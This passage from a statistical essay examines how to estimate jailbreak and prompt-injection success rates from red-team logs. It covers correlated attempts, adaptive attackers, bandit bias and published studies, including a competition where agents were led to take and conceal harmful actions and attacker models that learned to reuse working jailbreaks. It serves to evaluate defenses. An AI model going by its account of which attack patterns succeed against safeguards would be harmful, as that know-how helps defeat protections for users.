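Even a weak correlation of 0.1 cuts the log's effective sample size nearly in half, to about 105 attempts. The last row is the earlier case where all 40 harmful outputs fall in 4 of the 20 sessions, so each session counts as a single observation.

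More attempts by the same people add little precision. If ρ is 0.1, extending 20 sessions from 10 attempts to 100 raises the effective sample size from 105 to only 183. A team could get about the same precision from 200 attempts by running 100 sessions of two. The effective sample size of 20 sessions cannot exceed $20/\rho$, or 200, however long the sessions are.

This makes a small study with many participants more informative than its number of attempts suggests. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attempts, about four each, and 52 succeeded. If ρ were 0.1 and everyone had made the same number of attempts, the 82 would give as much information as about 63 independent attempts. In Anthropic's log, about 50 people made some 31,000 attempts. If ρ were the same and each person's attempts were treated as one long session,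 those would be equivalent to only about 500 independent attempts.

The correlation can also be negative. A worker who must cover five topics aims exactly one attempt at hate, which reduces the variation in hateful outputs in the same way as the quota discussed at the start. If 30% of these attempts succeed, the variance factor is about 0.75. Each harm has its own ρ, so a log with a few fraud specialists may need a large correction for fraud and almost none for privacy.

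Attempts in a session can be alike (a positive ρ) because attackers have fixed but different habits, or because urn attackers all start the same and reinforce whatever works. These two kinds of attacker can generate identical logs, so no statistical test can separate them. An experiment might, for example by hiding the results from some attackers and checking whether their sessions still differ as much.

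The variance factor also assumes that session length is independent of success. If attackers stop when they succeed, as in the example with strong and weak attackers, the pooled rate converges to 9.1% as the log grows, not to the average attacker's success rate of 27.5%. Widening the error bars does not correct this bias.

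## Which estimates survive when attackers react to refusals

An attacker who switches from fraud to hate after a refusal changes the number of attempts in each category, but not necessarily the rate at which fraud attempts succeed. If the category success rates $s$ stay constant, an analyst can estimate them from an adaptive log with the same Beta update as before, without knowing how the attackers chose their targets. Estimates of the attempt mix π and the outcome probabilities θ do depend on how the attackers chose.

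### How the attacker's choices cancel

The argument needs four premises:

- The target's reply depends only on the current attempt, not on earlier ones.
- Every attempt aimed at category $c$ succeeds with the same probability $s_c$.
- The attacker uses only the recorded history, and perhaps chance, to pick the next category and to decide when to stop.
- The log contains every attempt.

Let $c_t$ be the category of attempt $t$, let $y_t$ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if not, and let $H_{t-1}$ be the record of all earlier attempts. The probability of the whole log is a product of choices and replies:

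$$P(\text{log} \mid s) = \prod_t P(c_t \mid H_{t-1})\; s_{c_t}^{\,y_t}(1-s_{c_t})^{1-y_t} = \Bigl[\prod_t P(c_t \mid H_{t-1})\Bigr] \times \prod_c s_c^{\,x_c}(1-s_c)^{n_c - x_c}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of attempts aimed at $c$ and $x_c$ the number that succeeded. The bracket describes the attackers. It may be hopelessly complicated, but it doesn't contain $s$, so it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior to a total of 1. (Any rule for stopping adds factors of the same kind, and they cancel too.)

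For fraud in the invented log, the posterior for the success rate is again Beta(12.5, 38.5), with a mean of 24.5% and a 95% interval of 13.8% to 37.0%. Under the four premises, this posterior is correct whether the attackers planned all their attempts in advance or switched from fraud to another category after every refusal.

Statisticians call this setting a *multi-armed bandit*, after a gambler who chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the harm categories correspond to the machines. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that the posterior is the same for every choice rule that could have produced the history, and for any order of the attempts. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the same cancellation for hypothesis tests, where the probability of the log under one set of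 success rates is divided by its probability under another. That ratio doesn't depend on the choice rule either.

The theory of missing data gives a more general version. Each attempt could have gone to any of the five categories, but the log shows the reply for only one, so the other four replies are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that decides which data are missing. For Bayesian inference he gave two conditions. The data must be *missing at random*, which here means that the attacker's choice may depend on replies in the log but not on the unseen ones. The parameters that govern the choices must also be *distinct* from $s$, so that knowing how the attacker chooses gives no information about the success rates. Inference about how an estimate varies over repeated exercises also requires that the pattern of missing replies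 not depend on the observed ones, and an adaptive attacker breaks that condition by definition.

### Which premises hold in practice

Organizers can partly control whether a reply depends only on the current attempt. If several attempts share one conversation, the target's earlier refusals remain in its context and may affect its next answer. Starting every attempt in a new conversation prevents this, but it doesn't help if the developer patches the model during testing or restricts accounts with many refusals.

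Missing attempts can heavily bias an estimated success rate. Suppose the true rate is 20% and attackers submit all their successes but only half of their failures. The logged rate will then be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a subtler example, in which only the second of two rounds is visible and the player picks a certain option in that round only after a success in the first. Similarly, a red-team log might contain one successful attempt at fraud but omit an earlier success without which the attacker wouldn't have made it. With a uniform prior, the visible success gives an estimate of 2/3 for fraud's success rate. If the hidden success was also at fraud, the estimate should be 3/4, and if it was at hate, 2/3 is correct. The analyst can't choose between these estimates without knowing the attacker's rule.

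Attackers also know things that are not in the log. An attacker who practiced on the target last week may try fraud because it worked then. This choice is evidence that fraud's success rate is high, but the Beta update does not use it. In Rubin's terms, the parameters are no longer distinct. This is fairly harmless, because logged fraud attempts still succeed at rate $s$ and the observed share of successes still converges to $s$. Slides from a workshop at NISS, a US statistics institute, state more generally that maximum-likelihood estimates remain valid without distinctness but lose some efficiency.

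### Constant success rates and rewording

The weakest premise is that $s$ is constant within a category. A category such as fraud contains many possible requests, and each can be worded in many ways. An attacker who rewords a refused request stays in the same category but may have a very different chance of success with the new wording.

Suppose fraud contains two kinds of request, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. Attackers who choose between them at random succeed 30% of the time. Attackers who repeat the same kind after a success and switch after a refusal end up making 64% of their attempts with the easier kind, so they succeed 36% of the time. Attackers who find the easier kind and stick to it succeed 50% of the time. The target is identical in all three cases. The Beta posterior will narrow around whichever rate the attackers produce, and the analyst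 can't tell from the category counts that another group of attackers would produce a different one.

If the log records the kind of request, the analyst can treat each kind as its own category. The factorization then works again, but each estimate is based on fewer attempts. This is less useful when attackers invent a new wording every time. Suppose their success rates are 10%, 20% and 30% on their first three attempts, and they stop at the first success or after the third attempt. A session then has 2.62 attempts and 0.496 successes on average, so the pooled rate is 18.9%. This is almost twice the 10% rate of an attacker with a single try, and more than a third below the 30% rate on the third attempt.

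Because the log records the number of earlier refusals, it could in principle give a separate success rate for each number. But those rates would mix the effect of rewording with fixed differences between attackers, because the attackers still trying after several refusals are the weaker ones.

### A case where the premises hold

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, deliberately used adaptive choice to measure a model's behavior on a fixed list of $M$ prompts with as few replies as possible. Every reply received a yes/no label, and each prompt had its own success probability and Beta posterior. They wanted to estimate how many prompts had a success probability above a threshold.

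After each reply, an algorithm calculated which prompt would reduce the variance of that number the most in expectation, and chose that prompt next. The calculation needs a value for each prompt's unknown probability. A *greedy* version used the posterior means, while *Thompson sampling* drew random values from the posteriors. Longjohn and colleagues compared both with a *round-robin* that went through the prompts in a fixed order. They ran each method 1,000 times, with a budget of 50 replies per prompt on average in every run. To save money, they generated a pool of replies in advance for the algorithms to draw from.

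The posteriors needed no correction for the adaptive choice because the setup nearly guaranteed the four premises. The model answered each prompt in a new conversation, the wording of each prompt stayed fixed, the algorithm used only the recorded labels, and every reply was included.

The first test compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on 80 prompts from a benchmark of open-ended questions. A third model chose between their answers, and its choice was the label. Both adaptive methods reduced the variance faster than the round-robin. Their estimates of the number of prompts above the threshold were fairly stable after about 35 replies per prompt, while the round-robin estimate was still falling after 50.

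The second test is closer to red teaming. It measured how often GPT-4o mini refused 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, with a threshold of 95%. The adaptive methods had no clear advantage, because the model refused most requests almost every time and all three methods spent most of their budget confirming this. In a simulation where half of the prompts clearly missed the threshold, the adaptive methods did better again, because they soon stopped testing those prompts.

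The refusal results also show that success rates can vary widely within a real category. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it refused 98 of the 100 requests. With 50 random replies to each request, the best estimate was that 94 requests had a refusal probability above 95%, and at least one was almost never refused. An attacker who found that request could raise the observed success rate from nearly 0 to nearly 100% by repeating it, without any change in the model. Longjohn and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a separate refusal probability for each prompt, and accept that their conclusions apply only to the prompts on their list.

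### Abandoned categories and the prior

Adaptive attackers leave some categories with very few attempts. If they stop attempting self-harm prompts after three refusals, the estimated success rate for that category is 12.5% with a prior of half a pseudo-count each for success and refusal. With one pseudo-count each, the estimate is 20% and the 95% interval extends up to 60%. The posterior is still correct given the prior, but it depends heavily on which prior is chosen.

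Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, address this sensitivity by estimating the prior from many experiments at once. They prove that an analyst can fit the prior by maximum likelihood as though the experiments were not adaptive. A popular shortcut, which skips the prior and works from the distribution of the observed averages, gives biased results. They applied their method to 61 trials by the fashion retailer ASOS, whose rules for stopping a trial are secret. A red-team analyst with logs from many similar models is in much the same position. However, the proofs assume normally distributed data, so it is doubtful that they apply to categories with only three attempts.

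### Right given the log, wrong on average

The posterior for $s$ is conditional on one particular log. The frequentist properties of an estimate describe how it would behave if the same attackers repeated the whole exercise many times with the same true $s$. Adaptive choice does affect those properties.

Suppose $s$ is 0.3 and each session has at most two attempts, with a second only if the first succeeds. A session has a success rate of 0 with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3 there is a second attempt, which brings the session's rate to 1 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. The average session rate is therefore

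$$0.3 \times (0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.195,$$

about a third too low. But the sessions contain 0.39 successes and 1.3 attempts on average, and 0.39/1.3 is exactly 0.3. Other stopping rules change the average session rate in either direction, while the pooled rate keeps converging to the truth.

| The attacker stops | Average of session rates | Pooled rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|
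| After one attempt | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| At the first refusal, or after two attempts | 0.195 | 0.3 |
| At the first refusal, however late | 0.168 | 0.3 |
| At the first success, however late | 0.516 | 0.3 |

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, explain the downward bias. If the first attempts at a category happen to go well, the attacker makes more of them, which pull the average back towards the true value, but if they go badly, the attacker leaves and the average stays low. They prove that the bias is downward if a better record never makes the attacker less likely to choose a category and if that record doesn't affect the choice among the other categories.

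They also work out a small case exactly. An attacker tries hate and fraud once each, then uses a third attempt on whichever did better, or on hate if they tie. With true success rates of 30% for hate and 10% for fraud, their formulas give average estimates of 29.0% and 6.9%. The bias is much worse for fraud, the less successful category, whose average estimate is nearly a third below its true rate.

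Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) chose the title *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* as a reply to that paper, which they consider misleading for practitioners because it covers only the case where the category and the end point are fixed in advance. Stopping after a success biases the estimate upward, as in the last row of the table. So does choosing the category with the highest observed rate for the headline. If five categories all have a true rate of 20% and receive 40 attempts each, the highest of the five observed rates will be about 27% on average.

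For a category chosen in advance, Shin and colleagues give the bias as

$$E[\hat{s}] - s = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s},\, N)}{E[N]},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in the session and $\hat{s}$ the share that succeeded. In the two-attempt example the covariance is 0.1365, and dividing it by 1.3 gives the missing 0.105. They also prove that the expected number of successes equals $s$ times the expected number of attempts, whatever the stopping rule, as long as the expected number of attempts is finite. This is why pooling works over many sessions. It requires all attackers to share the same $s$, which fails if some are more skilled than others. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives broader conditions under which the averages converge to the truth.

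The Beta posterior uses pooled counts, so it shares this good behavior when the log contains many independent sessions. One long session is riskier. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the size of the bias for a family of bandit rules. Under UCB1, a standard rule that favors options with a good record or few tries, the bias is comparable to the standard error when two options tie for best, which is large enough to distort a one-sided test. The bias is far smaller for options that are clearly worse, and smaller still for a single best option. Human attackers don't follow UCB1, but the result suggests that the bias is worst for categories that attackers find about equally promising.

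A 95% Bayesian interval can also miss a fixed true $s$ in more than 5% of repetitions. In *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, Du, Nair and Janson (2025) prove that as every category accumulates attempts, the Bayesian interval comes to match the ordinary confidence interval for any reasonable prior. But both can miss too often if the design is *unstable*, meaning that the number of attempts per category stays unpredictable even in a very long log. The urn attacker from the previous section is unstable because the share of attempts aimed at hate settles at a different level in every run. Under the four premises, the Bayesian interval still contains $s$ 95% of the time on average over values drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for each value.

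### The attempt mix has no such protection

Attackers' choices don't cancel out when estimating π, because those choices are the data. The multinomial model treats them as independent draws from a fixed mix, an assumption that can be very wrong even for a simple adaptive attacker.

Take hate and fraud again, with success rates of 0.3 and 0.1. The attacker stays with a category after a success and switches after a refusal with probability $q$. An attempt at hate leads to a switch with probability $0.7q$, and an attempt at fraud with probability $0.9q$. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance. If μ is hate's share of the attempts,

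$$\mu \times 0.7q = (1-\mu) \times 0.9q, \qquad \mu = \frac{0.9}{1.6} = 0.5625.$$

The $q$ cancels, so the long-run mix is the same for every $q$ above 0. With $q = 1$, this is the "play-the-winner" rule that Marvin Zelen proposed for clinical trials in 1969, in which the next patient gets the same treatment if it just worked. Zhang's *Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials* reviews the rule and gives the general formulas for the share and its variance.

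Although the attacker has no lasting preference for either category, hate gets more than half of the attempts because the target refuses it less often. The attempt mix therefore depends partly on the target. If the developer cuts hate's success rate to 0.05, the same attacker shifts towards fraud, and fraud's outcome probability rises from 4.4% to 5.1%. The model would look worse on fraud even though its defenses there haven't changed. A forecast for a new model therefore can't safely reuse the old attempt mix, even if the attackers and their habits are the same.

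The precision of the estimated mix does depend on $q$. The chance that the next attempt aims at hate is $1 - 0.7q$ after an attempt at hate and $0.9q$ after an attempt at fraud. The difference between them,

$$\lambda = 1 - 1.6q,$$

is the correlation between the categories of neighboring attempts. At a distance of $k$ attempts the correlation is $\lambda^k$. Adding up the correlations at all distances gives the factor by which the variance of hate's share differs from the independent case:

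$$1 + 2(\lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots) = \frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

For 200 attempts, the independent model gives hate's share of the attempts a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. For hateful outputs as a share of all attempts, it gives 2.6 points. The true values for this attacker are:

| q | λ | Variance factor for the mix | SD of hate's share of attempts | Effective sample size for the mix | SD of the hateful-output rate |
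|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.25 | 1.8 points | 800 | 2.9 points |
| 0.625 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 points | 200 | 3.0 points |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 4 | 7.0 points | 50 | 3.5 points |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 11.5 | 12 points | 17 | 4.5 points |

Adaptation can make an interval too wide or too narrow. An attacker who switches after every refusal alternates between the categories more evenly than chance would, and the independent model's interval for the mix is twice as wide as it should be. With $q = 0.1$, the attacker stays in one category for long stretches, and the independent model's interval should be more than three times as wide as it is. Its nominal 95% interval contains the long-run share only about 44% of the time.

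In every row, the estimated rate of hateful outputs (last column) varies more than the independent model predicts, even where the mix of targeted categories varies less, because each hateful output is followed by another attempt at hate. At $q = 0.625$, the sequence of targeted categories is statistically indistinguishable from independent draws, so an analyst who checked only the targets would find nothing wrong, but the model's interval for hateful outputs would still be too narrow.

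## What red-team data show about attempts after a refusal

The category-switching attackers in the previous section are hypothetical. Real logs could show whether success rates and the mix of attempts stay constant, and whether one result affects the next attempt, but most published logs cover only part of this. Competition organizers collect hundreds of thousands of human attempts but mostly publish totals. Researchers who test automated attackers report what happened at each step, but they choose the target harm in advance, so the attacker can't change it.

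### People in competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models acting as agents. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in outside data that the agent reads. Each of the 41 scenarios specified one harmful action, and in most, an attack counted only if the agent also concealed the action from its user. The organizers hid the models' names, but participants saw each response immediately and could switch freely between scenarios and models.

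The log contains 271,588 chats (single attempts), 67,634 submissions (chats that participants sent to the automated judges after reading the response) and 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission. The rate per submission partly measures how well participants recognized a success, since they chose what to submit. The rate per chat counts all 203,954 unsubmitted chats as failures. If 1% of those would have passed, it would be 3.9%.

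For every model, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Independent attempts with a constant success rate would produce this pattern, but so can dependent attempts. For example, the earlier attacker succeeds on 30% of hate attempts and 10% of fraud attempts, stays with a category after a success and always switches after a refusal. Starting from a random category, this attacker succeeds on 20% of first attempts and about 21% of attempts in the long run, so a plot of total successes against attempts looks straight. Yet the long-run success rate is 25.9% for attempts that follow a success and 20.0% for attempts that follow a refusal.

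Turnover can hide learning too. Suppose everyone succeeds on 2% of their first hundred attempts and 4% of later ones. If enough newcomers keep arriving that half of all attempts always come from people in their first hundred, the pooled rate stays at 3%, even though everyone who stays longer doubles their success rate.

The real curves were only roughly straight. Three models had steeper stretches between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found effective strategies and then reused them. The curves for two other models bent sharply when participants discovered attacks that worked almost unchanged in many scenarios. One person supplied all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successes, which covered 21 scenarios and 9 models, so these successes are far from independent observations.

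Effort was about as concentrated as in Anthropic's 2022 log, with the 50 most active participants accounting for about 88% of activity, which makes the published error bars doubtful. For scenarios where the agent used software tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow corresponds to roughly 90,000 independent attempts. If participants' own success rates varied with a standard deviation of two percentage points (an intraclass correlation of only 0.01) and the 50 most active people contributed equally, the correct interval would be about four times as wide.

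The strongest evidence against a constant success rate comes from the researchers' rerun of 2,679 of the successful attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of them worked, compared with 8.5% of attempts in the competition. Attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. The Claude models' success rates in the competition were between 0.5% and 1.3%, so a participant who found a working attack and repeated it could go from about one success in a hundred attempts to one in two without changing the target or the harmful action.

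This effect is only partly visible in the published counts because the organizers removed exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario. Removing duplicates makes sense for counting distinct attacks, but it discards the attempts in which someone repeats what just worked. A log used to estimate how attackers react has to keep those attempts.

According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the mix of attempts in the 2025 agent competition changed by design, because the organizers introduced new target behaviors in four weekly waves. Success rates per session ranged from 7.0% for making an agent adopt conflicting objectives to 17.1% for breaches of confidentiality, so the overall rate could rise or fall from week to week without any change in the models. Prizes for the first success against a target also gave participants a reason to move on to unbroken targets. The paper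 warns that one model's late entry may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. If participants had improved by then, that rate depends on when the model was tested as well as on the model itself.

People also learn from attacks they receive. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) follows players who attack one another with prompt injections. Targets were about equally likely to attack someone else within a week whether or not the attack they received had succeeded (a difference of 0.07 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.32). But among targets who did attack, the probability of reusing the received attack was 31.2 points higher if it had succeeded. This finding is correlational, and it concerns the text of attacks, not their harm category. It still casts doubt on the assumption that attackers' sessions are independent of one another, which the effective sample sizes above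 rely on.

### Does an automated attacker gain from seeing refusals?

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this directly at Google DeepMind as part of a study on detecting misuse. An attacker model had up to ten turns at each of 100 harmful queries. After each turn it learned whether the attempt had got past a monitor and whether the target's response was harmful. The researchers ran the procedure 20 times per query and compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If $M$ of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, they estimated the chance of at least one success in $T$ independent repetitions as

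$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{20}\right)^T.$$

Summed over the 100 queries, independent repetition succeeded more often than adaptation for every $T$ from 2 to 10. So for $T = 2$, an attempt made after a failure succeeded less often than a fresh first attempt at the same query would have. Differences between easy and hard queries can't explain the result, because the comparison is within each query.

The formula also slightly underestimates how often repetition succeeds, yet repetition still did better. The formula is concave in the success rate, so random error in $M$ makes the estimate too low on average. For a query with a true success rate of 5%, ten independent tries would succeed at least once 40% of the time, but the formula gives an average of about 34%.

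The result held after the researchers improved the attacker's instructions, which raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. In another variant, where the attacker also saw three random successful and failed attempts from other runs, adaptation came out ahead by a negligible margin. Kramár and colleagues note that their finding doesn't contradict earlier work on adaptive attacks, which had not made this comparison. The finding covers one attacker setup and one kind of harm, cyberattacks. For that setup, a constant success rate per query is a reasonable approximation, though it may slightly overstate how often later attempts succeed.

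### When successes occur

Several studies report the step at which attacks first succeeded. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. One attack method refined each request over up to three steps. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five harmful objectives and three models. *AMT-X* (2026) describes an attacker that works through four planned phases. In one test, this attacker was run with seven goals against six models, for a total of 42 cases.

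| Study | Cases | Succeeded at the first step | Succeeded later, out of the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco, Fable 5 | 7,826 | 247 (3.2%) | 230 of 7,579 (3.0%) in two more steps |
| Franco, Fable 5.1 | 7,826 | 364 (4.7%) | 306 of 7,462 (4.1%) in two more steps |
| Owiredu-Ashley | 15 | 3 (20%) | 1 of 12 (8%) in up to nine more rounds |
| *AMT-X* | 42 | 7 (17%) | 34 of 35 (97%) in three more phases |

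(The step counts for the two Fable models add up to 477 and 670, whereas the study's table of confirmed successes has 393 and 685, so the percentages are approximate.)

Against Fable 5, the first step produced more successes than the next two combined. Franco concludes that further steps bring attackers diminishing returns. This is true of the totals, but it doesn't show that a refusal makes the next attempt at the same request less likely to succeed. Suppose 7.7% of the requests had a 41% chance of success at every step and the rest had none. The expected numbers of successes at successive steps would then be 247, 145 and 85, which add up to the observed total of 477. The easy requests succeed early and drop out, just as the strong attackers did in the earlier example. The data therefore rule out a single success rate for all requests at all steps, but they are compatible with a rate that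 differs between requests and stays constant across steps.

The same study finds that adaptive methods caused most of the successes against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The three-step search succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5, while a method that made one attempt without feedback succeeded on 0.4%. The methods also differ in ways other than feedback, including that the search gets more tries. On Fable 5.1, the search succeeded on 8.8% of requests and the single attempt on 7.6%, though that round also used a different attacker model. Without a comparison like the one at Google DeepMind, we can't say how much of the search's advantage comes from reacting to refusals.

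In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, three of the four successes came in the first round. The fourth is the only clear case of success after adaptation. The target refused outright in the first round, the attacker changed its approach, and the second response scored 4 on a five-point scale of compliance. It was the only success in 100 later rounds, spread across the 12 conversations that continued past the first. Each combination was run only once, so we can't tell whether repeating the original request would have worked as well.

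Scores in the unsuccessful conversations drifted towards refusal by rounds six to ten. The target may have become more cautious because it saw the whole conversation, including its own refusals. That would contradict the assumption that a reply depends only on the current attempt. But the attacker may also have got worse, since in longer preliminary runs it gradually abandoned its objective after about 15 turns. In three rounds of the main experiment, the attacker model refused to produce an attack, which could be mistakenly logged as a refusal by the target.

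The results from *AMT-X* suggest the opposite. Of its 41 successes, 7 came in the first phase, none in the second, 4 in the third and 30 in the fourth, when only 31 cases were still open. The method puts most of its effort into the fourth phase by design, so the timing mainly reflects the plan rather than a reaction to refusals. Still, an analyst who assumed a constant success rate per attempt would estimate it at 9% after the first two phases, from 7 successes in 77 attempts, and would underestimate the fourth-phase rate by a factor of about ten.

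Attackers can also carry experience from one session to the next. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, built an attacker that stores its successes and consults the most similar ones when it starts a new test case. It succeeded in 72.5% of 810 cases against one coding agent, and 91.1% of these successes took at most four steps, where a step can be an attempt or a preparatory action. The best of four existing methods reached 59.1% with retries. The attacker could combine several of those methods, so its lead doesn't show how much memory alone helped.

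Because of that memory, later test cases depend on the results of earlier ones. Guo and colleagues report that the order in which successes entered the memory had little effect on overall performance, which is mildly reassuring for an analyst estimating the average success rate. Exchangeability is a much stronger condition, because an attacker could reach the same average whatever the order of the successes and still do much better in the second half of each run.

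### Attackers trained on their successes

Larger changes appear when the attacker model itself is trained on its successes. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the follow-up to the three-run study described earlier, examined which attacks became dominant during training. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviors, and a training step then made successful attacks more likely. The training rewarded only whether an attack succeeded.

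One family of attacks grew in all three original runs:

| Run | Share of attempts, rounds 1–3 | Share of attempts, rounds 22–24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 41.1% |

From the start, this family had a larger share of the successes than of the attempts. That would favor its growth, though the final shares differ a lot between runs, as they do for the urn attacker.

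Tava also made three new runs and matched each attack to the most similar attack on the same behavior in the previous round. In rounds 2 to 12, an attack was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if that earlier attack had succeeded. The difference was nearly the same in a run where the target model never changed, so it can't be a side effect of the target's training.

The run with the unchanging target is also the clearest evidence here against a constant success rate. Between 19% and 41% of its attempts succeeded in rounds 7 to 12, and between 51% and 67% in rounds 21 to 24, although the target model and the 96 behaviors stayed the same. A Beta posterior from all 36,864 attempts would have a 95% interval only about one percentage point wide, but it would be centered on an average that doesn't match the attacker's success rate in either the early or the late rounds.

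The attempts also became more alike. In the last four rounds of this run, 80% to 92% of them began with the same four words. Each round still had 1,536 attempts, but they covered a much narrower range of attacks, so they gave less evidence of how the model would respond to other attacks.

The attacker had to write 16 attacks for every behavior in every round, so the mix of attempts across harms could not change. The attacks drifted in style, which can raise the success rate $s$ within a category but doesn't show whether an attacker free to choose the harm would move from fraud to hate.

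The evidence linking reward to narrowing is weaker. None of the new runs was repeated, and one automated classifier decided every success, so the attacker may have learned that classifier's biases. In the original runs, families that were over-represented among successes did not reliably grow in the next round (the rank correlations were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Tava therefore treats the link as likely but unproven. The rise in the measured success rate was observed directly and doesn't depend on this link.

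### How far the results conflict

In Google DeepMind's experiments, ten turns of feedback helped the attacker less than ten fresh starts, while in Tava's, feedback made the attacker far more successful. Google DeepMind's attacker learned from a short history of its own attempts at one query, most of which had failed. Tava's attacker updated its weights after each round of 1,536 attempts, learning from successes on many behaviors at once.

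Attackers may learn more from a success than from a refusal, because a success identifies something that works, while a refusal rules out only one of a huge number of possible attempts. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks that had worked once often worked again when rerun, which fits this explanation. So does the fact that players reused attacks that had succeeded against them. But the attacker at Google DeepMind gained almost nothing from seeing other runs' successes, which fits the explanation poorly. Perhaps three examples were too few, or the successes were too specific to help elsewhere. No study here varies the amount and kind of feedback while keeping everything else fixed, so the explanation remains a guess.

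For the estimates above, the length of the campaign probably matters more than whether the attacker can adapt. Over a handful of attempts at one request, the best-controlled comparison found no gain from adapting. For campaigns that short, a constant success rate per request is a fair starting point, as long as the analyst allows for large differences between requests. Over thousands of attempts, attackers can find an attack that works and reuse it, and the success rate for a whole category can more than double without any change in the target. Most of the evidence for long campaigns comes from an automated attacker that updates its weights. The human competitions also show reuse, but their published totals don't show how much any one person improved.

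### Changes of harm category

None of these studies measures how often attackers change harm category after a refusal. In the automated experiments, the researchers assigned a harm to each run, so attackers couldn't switch. *What Victims Take Away* comes closest, because its players' later behavior depended on whether an attack had worked, but it tracks reused text rather than changes in harm category. Anthropic's 2022 log can't be used to measure switching without the order of each worker's attempts. A suitable log may exist elsewhere, but these sources provide no empirical estimate of the switching probability $q$ from the previous section.

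The published results don't show whether people switch after most refusals or only after a few. The precision of the attempt mix is therefore unknown, because the effective sample size for the mix depends heavily on $q$.

The organizers of the prompt-injection competition could probably find out whether people switch to a different kind of harm after a failed attempt. Participants chose freely among scenarios with different harmful actions, and Dziemian and colleagues gave the full dataset to the UK and US government institutes for AI security. If the records include the order of each person's attempts, an analyst could group the scenarios by harm and count how often people changed group after a failure and after a success. The analyst would need to be careful, because people may leave a scenario after a success only because they have finished with it, and the organizers opened new scenarios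 partway through.

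## Testing a log for dependence and changing the model

An analyst who knows the order of the attempts and who made each one can check a log for most of the dependence described above. If a check finds dependence, the analyst can often replace the multinomial model with a different one.

### Switching after refusals and after successes

One check for reaction is to count how often attackers change category after each kind of result. The invented log has 20 sessions of 10 attempts, so it contains 180 pairs of neighboring attempts. Suppose they divide as follows (harmless answers count as refusals here):

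| Previous attempt | Switched category | Stayed | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87 | 58 | 60% |
| Success | 7 | 28 | 20% |

If the previous result made no difference, both rows would have a switching rate of about 94/180, or 52%. We would then expect 75.7 switches after a refusal and 18.3 after a success. Each of the four counts differs from its expected value by 11.3, so the chi-square statistic is

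$$11.3^2\left(\frac{1}{75.7}+\frac{1}{69.3}+\frac{1}{18.3}+\frac{1}{16.7}\right) \approx 18.$$

With independent pairs, chance would produce a value this large about twice in 100,000 logs.

But the pairs may not be independent. Suppose five of the sessions belong to specialists, who mostly stay in one category and often succeed, and the other 15 to roamers, who switch constantly and rarely succeed:

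| Sessions | Switched after a refusal | Switched after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 specialists | 1 of 16 (6%) | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| 15 roamers | 86 of 129 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| All 20 | 87 of 145 (60%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |

The totals and the chi-square of 18 are the same as before, but neither group switches more after a refusal. The gap appears only because most of the pairs that follow a success come from specialists.

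### Shuffling within sessions

A shuffling test avoids this mistake:

1. Calculate the gap between the two switching rates, which is 40 percentage points here.
2. Put the attempts of each session in random order, keeping each attempt's category and result together.
3. Recalculate the gap for the whole shuffled log.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times. The p-value is the number of shuffled logs with a gap at least as large as the real one, plus one, divided by 10,000.

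Shuffling leaves each session with its own categories and successes. If the gap comes from specialists and roamers, the shuffled logs will have a similar gap, so the real log's gap will not look unusual. If attackers react to refusals, shuffling removes most of the gap.

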